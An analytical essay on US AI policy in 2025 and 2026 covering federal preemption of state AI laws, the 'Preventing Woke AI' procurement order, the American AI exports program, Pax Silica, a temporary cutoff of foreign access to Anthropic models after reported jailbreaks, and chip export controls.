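The AI Action Plan proposed a study and a funding condition to address state laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, would evaluate whether state AI rules interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If it found that they did, it might claim the power to override them, though an AI model is not obviously a communications service.

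The funding condition applies to money that agencies can award at their discretion for AI projects. Agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. Read literally, the condition is fairly narrow. An agency could refuse to pay for an AI tutoring project in a state that had banned AI tutors, but it would have no reason to withhold the money over an unrelated law on hiring software.

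The White House then added that states should stay free to pass "prudent" laws, as long as these do not hold back innovation too much. It gave no test for telling a prudent law from a "burdensome" one, so the agencies that award the money would decide. This was still a concession, and Trump was less accommodating at the launch, where he called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", as the free-market think tank R Street Institute recalled in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

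### Faster permits and China's grid

The White House justified faster permits by pointing to China's rapidly growing grid. It wrote that environmental permitting and other regulations make it "almost impossible" to build data centers, chip factories and power plants in the United States at the necessary speed. The main proposals were:

- **Environmental reviews.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study a project's effects before they approve or fund it. An agency can skip the detailed study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect, which is called a categorical exclusion. The plan calls for new exclusions for data centers.
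- **Coordinated timetables.** A 2015 law created a process, known as FAST-41, in which agencies agree on a public schedule for a large project's permits. The plan would extend it to all eligible data centers and the energy projects that supply them.
- **Wetlands and streams.** Developers need a permit under the Clean Water Act to fill them in. The plan suggests one nationwide permit for data centers, which would approve the whole category in advance and would not require developers to notify the government before building.
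- **Federal land.** Agencies with a lot of land would look for sites for data centers and their power plants.

The comparison with China supports only part of this. China has added a lot of generating capacity, which is a good reason for the US to build power plants and transmission lines faster. But data centers use power, so one that gets its wetlands permit early may just wait longer for a grid connection. Data centers on private land often need no review under the National Environmental Policy Act, though local zoning boards and utilities can also delay them.

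The White House wanted to keep old power plants from closing too soon, get more out of the grid's existing lines and quickly connect "reliable, dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn on when needed. It named geothermal, nuclear fission and nuclear fusion. It used China's growth to argue for building these sources, though most of what China added in 2025 was solar and wind.

The permitting section also contains a new restriction. The White House wanted the domestic AI computing stack to use American products, and the energy and telecommunications systems that support it to contain no information technology from foreign adversaries. For the sake of security, it accepted that this could make construction slower or more expensive.

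Trump's permitting order, issued on the same day as the plan, gave agencies instructions on many of these points.

### Two failures in Congress

The plan's cautious wording about states followed the heavy defeat of a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. House Republicans passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate commerce committee, championed it in the Senate. He argued that the country needed it to beat China, and rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

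Many Republicans objected to the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the White House published the plan, the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

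The lopsided vote overstates the opposition, because some senators who liked the idea voted with the majority once they saw it had lost. But the vote did show that the argument about racing China could not keep Republicans united when it conflicted with protecting children, local musicians or the powers of their own states.

House leaders tried again in November 2025, this time with the annual defense bill. Trump urged them on and warned that China would catch up easily if states kept their own rules. A provision on state consumer laws would normally be out of place in a defense bill, but the race argument linked those laws to national security. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected, as did Sanders and Hawley, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans would look for another route. In *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*,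 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts "at least two failed attempts" in Congress before Trump acted alone.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. He wrote that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Like most of the plan, the order does not name China.

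Trump made three complaints about state laws: that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, especially for startups; that states increasingly require companies to put "ideological bias" into models; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. Only the first has much to do with speed, and someone could make the other two without believing there is a race.

The order turned the plan's mild proposals into much stronger ones:

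| Subject | The plan, July 2025 | The order, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal money | Agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding | States with "onerous" AI laws lose leftover broadband money, and agencies study whether other grants can require a promise not to enforce such laws |
| FCC | Study whether state AI rules interfere with its work | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state laws |
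| FTC | Review cases from the Biden years | Explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state AI laws |
| Commerce Department | No role in judging state laws | Publish a list of onerous state AI laws |
| Justice Department | No role in challenging state laws | Create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws |
| What states may keep | "Prudent" laws | Child safety laws, most rules on data centers, and rules on the state's own use of AI |

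The exceptions in the last row limit only the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. They do not stop the Justice Department from suing a state over a law in one of the protected categories.

The broadband money comes from a program that Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. The order covers funds that states do not need for building networks. Trump wrote that fragmented AI rules threaten the program because AI applications rely on high-speed networks. That connection is weak, and the order goes well beyond the plan's idea of withholding AI money from states where it would do little good.

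An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but the federal law has to come from Congress or from an agency using powers that Congress gave it. DeSantis, a conservative governor, made this point about the order, as did Alan Butler, a privacy lawyer who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Butler wrote that the president lacks the authority to "eliminate" state laws.

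That is why the order relies on lawsuits, money and agency statements. One of its legal theories is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from confined pigs, even though almost all the farms it affected were in other states. So a state AI law is not unconstitutional just because it affects companies in other states.

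### The White House asks Congress to act

The order also required Sacks and Kratsios to write recommendations for a federal law, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. The four-page document has 27 recommendations in seven areas, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and to replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard".

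Sacks again invoked the race in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, saying that state rules "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race". The White House made the same point about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" in a statement quoted by CFO Dive. The administration also urged Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal AI regulator.

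The framework combined deregulation with other goals. Holland & Knight lawyers Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) list child safety and community protections among its priorities in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House also says Congress should make sure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reports.

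Republicans still did not agree on what a national law should contain. As Crossan and colleagues note, Blackburn had her own 291-page draft, which was much more prescriptive. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) observed that disagreements over AI go "well beyond Republican vs. Democrat" and that the framework did not resolve old disputes about protecting children and overriding states.

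The most serious attempt to write one came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of 4 June 2026 would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The 2025 moratorium had included no comparable requirement. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

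The two representatives' later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower than the executive actions. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and overrides only state laws that protect people less. That might satisfy many safety advocates, but companies would lose most of what they want from preemption, because California could still impose stricter rules than everyone else. Someone would also have to decide which of two quite different laws is "more protective".

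Trahan's position strengthened after the midterm elections. Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026), so Democrats will control the chamber from January 2027. At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI laws.

### Lawsuits and agencies

Colorado was the administration's main target. Its 2024 AI Act tried to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which automated decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, disadvantage a protected group. In his order, Trump singled out the law as one that "may even force AI models to produce false results".

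Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court. Before any judge had ruled, the state's legislators replaced it with a law based on notices to the public, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration got much of what it wanted without proving its legal theory. The lawsuits' influence is hard to judge, though, because Polis, a Democrat, had been asking legislators to change the original law since the day he signed it.

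The FTC then took up the same law. Trump's order had given its chairman 90 days, until March 2026, to issue a policy statement. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft. The draft's argument is roughly that federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so it overrides a state law that forces a developer to deceive them by making its model alter truthful answers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft describes a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

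The claim about altering truthful answers is the weak step in the argument. A lender can stop using a biased score to reject applicants without telling anyone anything false. EPIC also argues that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Two other cases involve xAI. California requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company in August 2026, Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported.

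The Minnesota case is awkward for the administration because the White House, in its plan, described malicious deepfakes as a risk "apparent to many Americans" and praised a federal law against sexual deepfakes. A ban on nudification apps also has very little to do with whether the United States or China builds better AI.

None of this seems to have deterred states, which were "increasingly" regulating AI six months after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The threat to their broadband money also went mostly unfulfilled. Broadband Breakfast's end-of-November 2026 review of the dispute describes the funding condition but does not report that any state had lost money under it.

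### Would fifty sets of rules lose the race?

One argument for preemption is that a developer trains a model once and then offers it across the country, which is why the White House calls AI development inherently interstate. If one state requires a test before release, the developer has to run it on the model it offers nationwide or keep the model out of that state. A large state can therefore set policy for the other 49, whose voters had no say.

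The costs also fall unevenly, since a startup with ten employees can't afford lawyers in every state as Google can. State legislators introduced more than 700 AI bills in 2025, according to DHInsights. A company has to keep track of all of them, even if it ends up complying with only a few. The R Street Institute sees a single standard as part of competing with China in an "AI Cold War".

The patchwork of state laws is a reasonable argument for uniform rules but a much weaker one for light rules, because a strict national law would also remove the patchwork. The 2025 moratorium would have achieved uniformity mostly by leaving AI without rules. The case for light rules therefore depends on the race with China, and its supporters need to show that state rules slow companies down enough to matter in that race.

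Critics reply that these safety rules cost little. The best example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Most leading developers were already publishing such plans. The obligations fall mainly on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. In the critics' view, a company that can spend billions of dollars on data centers will not fall behind China because of these requirements.

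State "safety rules" vary widely in the burden they impose. SB 53 is cheap to comply with, while Colorado's original law would have required assessments from many businesses that only used AI to make decisions, and the state itself decided that this was too much. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden, since most never pass and many concern things like political deepfakes or a state agency's own software. Judging whether state laws endanger the American lead would call for an estimate of how much each of the main laws costs and how many months of delay it causes. Neither Trump's order nor the White House's statements about the race provided one.

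The other reply is that states are acting because Congress has not. At least 18 states had passed AI laws before Congress had passed a general one, according to DHInsights. Trump implicitly conceded the point when he ordered action against state laws "until such a national standard exists". If the administration had blocked those laws before there was a national standard, nothing would have replaced them.

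State laws also give companies a reason to accept a federal one, since developers who face several sets of rules may agree to a single national law with real obligations. That looks like the bargain behind the Obernolte and Trahan draft. If preemption came first, developers would have much less reason to negotiate. Supporters of preemption would answer that a bad state law can do damage for years while Congress bargains, and Congress has been slow. Even so, the patchwork of state laws seems to be a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to block state laws before one exists.

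### "Preventing Woke AI"

The White House called for fewer rules on AI but added one for companies that sell models to the government. The plan recommends that the government contract only with developers of large language models "who ensure that their systems are objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", issued the same day, put this into effect by setting two requirements for the models that agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be neutral, without favoring "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

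Trump's examples included an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. A vendor that breaks the requirements can lose its contract and may have to pay to replace its system. On 11 December 2025, OMB told agencies how to apply the order. Trump signed his order on state laws the same day.

The White House hardly used the race with China to justify the new standard. It argued that AI shapes how Americans get information and so has to be trustworthy. Meeting the standard takes a developer time and money, just as complying with a state law would, but the White House did not suggest that this burden would help China.

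Critics compared the order to China's rules, saying that both governments were now telling companies which political views a model should not express. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers there train their models to avoid forbidden subjects. The comparison was easy to draw because the White House, under the same heading of the plan as the bias requirement, told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

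Defenders reply that the order covers only procurement. A Chinese company that breaks the content rules cannot legally offer its service to the public, whereas an American company loses the government as a customer but can still sell whatever it likes to others. They add that any buyer may decide what it wants, and that a government has good reason not to buy a chatbot that misstates history for political reasons. The order also lets vendors show their neutrality largely through disclosure, for example of the instructions they give a model.

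The two systems differ greatly in severity, but the procurement defense has limits. Developers usually sell much the same model to the government and the public, so a condition on federal contracts can change what everyone gets. Neutrality is also harder to check than accuracy, and officials who dislike an answer can call it biased. The administration plainly understood that it could use money to influence those it could not command, since it used the same method on states.

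In December 2025, Trump objected that Colorado was making companies build ideology into their models, yet his July order used federal contracts to influence the ideology of models. He could answer that his order aims at neutrality and Colorado's law did not, but Colorado's legislators also thought their law promoted fairness.

### Trump on guardrails, September to November 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to wait while safety measures caught up, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. Asked about it the next day, Trump said, "We can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Trump was using the race to turn down a request backed by Altman, whose company,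 OpenAI, had cited the same race in 2025 when asking him for fewer rules.

Xi visited Washington later that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence", his preferred term for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position. If so, both governments were declining to limit AI. After the summit he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and he likened fears of AI to the "hoaxes" of climate change and the Russia investigation. He also rejected working with China on the technology, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

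Trump's tone softened after the midterms. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in an interview broadcast on 8 November, and said he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He was wrong about China, whose content rules are much stricter than anything in American federal law. It would be fairer to say that China lacks the particular rules American safety advocates want.

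Eleven days later, Trump spoke at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He said AI was "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that needed careful management. But he told the other leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

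The two presidents were due to meet later that day. By the next morning Trump was saying he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), a brief item from a minor outlet. If the report is accurate, his position had changed greatly since his refusal in September. He had also changed his emphasis several times in ten weeks, so treating the latest remark as policy would be unwise.

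## Exporting American AI to other countries

The White House wanted American companies to sell every layer of AI technology, the "full AI technology stack", to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and it justified this almost entirely by the race with China. It wrote that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals, and that meeting it would stop those rivals from making American allies dependent on an adversary's technology. In this market-share view of the race, dependence is a problem only when the supplier is hostile.

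In the plan, the White House did not explain what joining the alliance involves, list any members, or promise that a country that joined would keep its access. Deals would have to meet American security requirements, and in another section the White House suggested tariffs on allies that sell adversaries products that American companies may not sell them.

### What the export order requires

The plan's only recommendation on exports was a Commerce Department program to collect proposals from groups of companies. Trump ordered the department to create it on the same day. The text of Executive Order 14320, in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), sets out the process:

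1. The Commerce Department publishes a call for proposals, and companies form consortia to answer it.
2. Each consortium offers a package that covers the whole stack. It names the countries it wants to sell to, explains who will build, own and run the data centers, lists the federal help it would like, and complies with export controls.
3. The secretary of commerce chooses packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of OSTP.
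4. The secretary of state coordinates financing for the chosen packages, as chair of a committee called the Economic Diplomacy Action Group.

Three federal agencies can help pay for these exports. The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans to foreign buyers of American goods. The International Development Finance Corporation can invest in a project or insure it against political risks, such as a government seizing a data center. The Trade and Development Agency funds feasibility studies and technical assistance. The order gave them no new money.

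In April 2026, the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export promotion agency, published detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The rules excluded suppliers from any "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. The table shows the main rules, with examples mostly from Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025).

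| Layer | Examples | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware, storage, cloud services and networking | Nvidia and AMD chips, Dell servers, Amazon and Microsoft cloud services | At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American |
| Data pipelines and labeling | Tools from Meta and Scale AI | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Models | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | The model's owner must be at least 51% American |
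| Security | Palo Alto Networks | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for health care, farming or finance | No supplier from a country of concern |

An American company, called the anchor member, has to lead each consortium, but foreign companies can supply much of the package. A French company, for example, could provide the data tools, security and applications. The 51% rule for hardware is only a presumption, so a package that falls short can still qualify. In exceptional cases, the department can let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" provide the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country.

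### From 78 applications to 33 consortia

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until late October 2025, to set up the program. That month it was still asking the public how the program should work, with comments due by 28 November, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It opened applications on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after the order.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department had expected. "This is a race America has to win," he added, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Officials also warned that the Commerce and State departments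 were short of staff for the work.

The department had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, but the Wilson Center found that it had not named any packages by 27 August. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named 33 consortia on 16 November. By then the department was calling the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, with several leading more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

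A chosen consortium goes on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. It can also get faster export license reviews and priority when the Commerce Department refers companies for federal financing. But the International Trade Administration warned applicants that selection does not guarantee a license, a loan or a customer. The Export-Import Bank has started an initiative called ExportAI, and the Development Finance Corporation has described how it could support data centers and power plants. By late August, no packages had been selected, and neither agency had publicly committed money to one.

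By the start of December 2026, the program had mainly produced a list of sellers. The large export deal that the department announced a week after the list was a separate agreement between governments. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) said it would authorize "tens of billions of dollars" of chip exports to Qatar, up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centers in Qatar. The deal has rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking who the customers are. The announcement does not mention the exports program, and the deal covers one layer of the stack.

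The Qatar figures are also ceilings. They show how many chips the department is willing to let companies ship, and buyers may order fewer.

### Would buyers be locked in?

The export policy makes most sense if early sales lead to later ones. In a Commerce Department press release, William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said the program would help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". That will last only if countries that buy American technology now find it expensive to switch later, and the White House published no estimate of that cost.

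How hard it is to switch from American to Chinese AI differs between chips, models and applications. A data center operator that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's has to buy new hardware and adapt software written for Nvidia's programming tools. That is a large expense, but operators replace AI chips every few years anyway, so they regularly get a chance to reconsider. Models are much easier to change. A developer can often connect an application to a different model with little new code, although it then has to test everything again. Applications may be the hardest to give up, for example once a hospital has trained its staff on one and connected it to patient records. But the hospital's supplier could still switch the application from an American model to a Chinese one without the doctors noticing.

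China is the best evidence that a big customer can stop buying American chips, since local chipmakers have taken much of Nvidia's market there. But China had unusual reasons to switch, because Washington had cut it off from the best American chips, and it had Huawei as an alternative. Most countries have no chipmaker of their own that could replace Nvidia, so they are probably locked in to American chips as long as the United States doesn't give them a strong reason to switch.

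The theory also holds that unserved customers will go to China. This is doubtful for chips for now, because China is short of advanced ones itself, and a country that can't get Nvidia's may have to wait. It is much more plausible for models, since anyone can download a strong Chinese model today. But the theory has a weakness in both markets. Customers can easily switch between models, so those who choose a Chinese one could switch back. Chip customers would be more likely to stay with a supplier, but China is a poor alternative for them.

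Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A rich Gulf state planning huge data centers will buy Nvidia's chips whenever Washington allows it. American loans and diplomacy would make more difference in a poorer country where a Chinese company is offering good terms.

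### Is a "full-stack package" a real product?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, liked most of the plan but called this proposal "deeply confused" in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He argued that nobody needs to buy the layers together. American chips can run anyone's models, and foreign customers can use American models on chips in another country or over the internet without importing anything. He therefore thought the proposal amounted to selling chips to allies under security rules. He didn't object to that in principle, but thought the plan left the important questions open, such as who counts as an ally and how many chips allies may have.

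The best argument for the package is that it suits how governments buy technology. A health ministry with few engineers wants a finished service and one company to call when something breaks, rather than having to choose chips, a model and a security system separately and make them work together. If a Chinese supplier offers that with a loan, five American companies that each sell one part may lose the contract even if every part is better. The International Trade Administration had such buyers in mind when it told applicants that they would have a stronger case in markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

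This is a good argument for offering packages to some customers, but not for requiring every seller to have one. The Commerce Department has been moving toward Mowshowitz's position. Its April rules already let a consortium that could supply all five layers sell only some of them in a deal, and the department promised to interpret the layers "expansively". From 30 November 2026 the department also accepted groups that companies form for a particular sale. These groups need to cover only the layers the buyer wants, according to the American AI Exports Program's website.

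Salesforce's package shows how loosely the idea can be applied. Stan reports that it combines the company's cloud system, its data-management software, its own and other companies' models, and its platform for AI agents. Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The package looks much like Salesforce's existing products, one for each layer, and it is hard to see how it would tie a foreign government to American chips.

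### Pax Silica and AI sovereignty

The State Department runs the diplomatic side of the export policy through Pax Silica, a declaration on AI supply chains that it launched in December 2025. The declaration brought together 24 governments, according to Kerry's *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). They agreed to cooperate on secure and resilient supply chains, including "efforts to partner on strategic stacks". The United States hosted a second summit in June 2026, where 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, the Wilson Center reports. Delegates discussed the security of AI infrastructure, critical minerals, semiconductors and common standards. In August, the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*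 (2026).

Under Pax Silica, allies are suppliers as well as customers. The United States needs minerals from countries other than China, and by July 2026 it had signed more than 28 agreements to get them. It also relies on allies for parts of the chipmaking process. The White House acknowledged in the plan that "America and its close allies" nearly monopolize many of the components. Countries that supply the stack have some bargaining power when they buy it.

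Many countries want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI they rely on. Kerry counts some 46 governments that have invested in about 135 sovereign AI projects. American officials have tried to present US exports as a way to gain that control. At a summit in India in February 2026, Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy.

The offer makes sense up to a point, because no country can make everything itself. Kerry and his colleagues concluded in their own report that not even the United States or China could develop AI entirely alone. The rule on National Champion Enterprises is a practical concession, since it would let a country use its own company's model on American chips. But the more it would cost a country to change suppliers, the less autonomy it has. The lock-in theory depends on that cost being high, so buyers would have little sovereignty if American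 officials succeeded in locking them in.

### The cutoff of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its latest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Wilson Center calls this a "temporary export control". The administration acted because Anthropic's partners had reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. Anthropic's leaders had already told the White House in March that the new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people involved in the discussions.

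Neither Kerry nor the Wilson Center gives the date of the order or names the law behind it. The term "export control" suggests the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses. Under the department's rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, which would explain how it could act so quickly. But someone who uses a model online receives its answers, not the model itself, so a court might not consider this an export.

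How the cutoff ended is also unclear. Kerry wrote on 1 July as though it were still in force. The Wilson Center, covering events up to late August, wrote about it in the past tense but did not say when it ended or whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreaks first.

The reaction abroad was angry. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for tech sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Foreign diplomats had already complained to Kerry that Project Glasswing, an early review of the Mythos model, was at first open only to American participants. The cutoff gave supporters of alternatives to American AI an excellent example, but the demand for alternatives already existed, since most of the sovereign AI projects that Kerry counts must have begun before June.

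The administration had a serious reason to act. If a model can help someone break into computer systems and its safeguards have failed, limiting access allows time to repair them, and American police can do little about a criminal abroad. But nationality is a crude way to decide who is dangerous. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the restriction also cut off a Japanese bank that wanted to use the model to find holes in its own software.

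In the plan, the White House avoided a conflict between exports and security by dividing the world into allies, who would get American technology, and adversaries, who would not. The order to Anthropic instead divided it into Americans and everyone else. Anthropic already did not offer its models in China, so most of the lawful customers who lost access were in the friendly countries that the export program was trying to win over. Officials could have defended a narrower order, limited to certain uses or to customers Anthropic had not vetted, without this contradiction.

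The cutoff also showed buyers that they can lose access to a closed American model overnight. By contrast, a country that has installed American chips keeps them if Washington changes its policy, though it may not get more. Nobody can remotely withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded, and many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The administration was trying to keep a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, but it also gave allies a reason to choose the rival products that the plan had warned about.

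The cost to American companies is hard to predict. Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, compares the cutoff to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. Barack Obama reassured Americans that one of the programs did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called for a European internet, and the European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry takes this as a warning about how long distrust can last. But by his own account, Europe is still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology companies thirteen years later. This is fairly good evidence for the lock-in theory, because it suggests that angry customers can stay with a supplier for years when leaving is hard.

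### New license rules for friendly countries

The conflict between exports and security returned in November 2026, this time over chips. Three days after the Commerce Department named its 33 consortia, its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that they will be diverted to prohibited buyers. Singapore was one of the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The bureau also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls.

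Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new license if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This helps American market share and probably makes the chips easier to track, but it is the opposite of what a government seeking AI sovereignty wants.

The same rule formally repealed Biden's system for rationing chips by country. That system had never been enforced, and the Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would drop it. The new restrictions name only five countries, while Biden's covered most of the world. They also make a place on the export program's menu more valuable, because a faster license review helps only sellers whose customers need a license.

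## Selling AI chips to China

The White House wrote in the plan that denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power was "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia had announced that the same administration would let it sell its H20 chip to China again. The plan does not mention the H20.

The administration defended the sales by saying that the H20 is not an advanced chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that it was only Nvidia's fourth best, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Whether the sales contradicted the plan therefore depends on how advanced the chip is, and it is much more advanced by some specifications than by others.

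### The plan's proposals on export controls

Most of the proposals were about enforcing existing rules. The White House wanted the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find out where buyers were diverting chips. It also wanted more checks on customers in high-risk countries, especially those where the department had no export control officer. It recommended that officials "explore" with industry whether AI chips could use location features to confirm that they were not in "countries of concern".

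The simplest way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message must come from within about 1,000 kilometers. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was nearby and not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also explain it. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, though a chip that never replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

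The White House also wanted export controls on parts for chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restricted the main machines, but a Chinese toolmaker could still buy many of the components and try to build its own. The plan called on allies to adopt the same controls. If they filled orders American companies had to refuse, the United States could respond with tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

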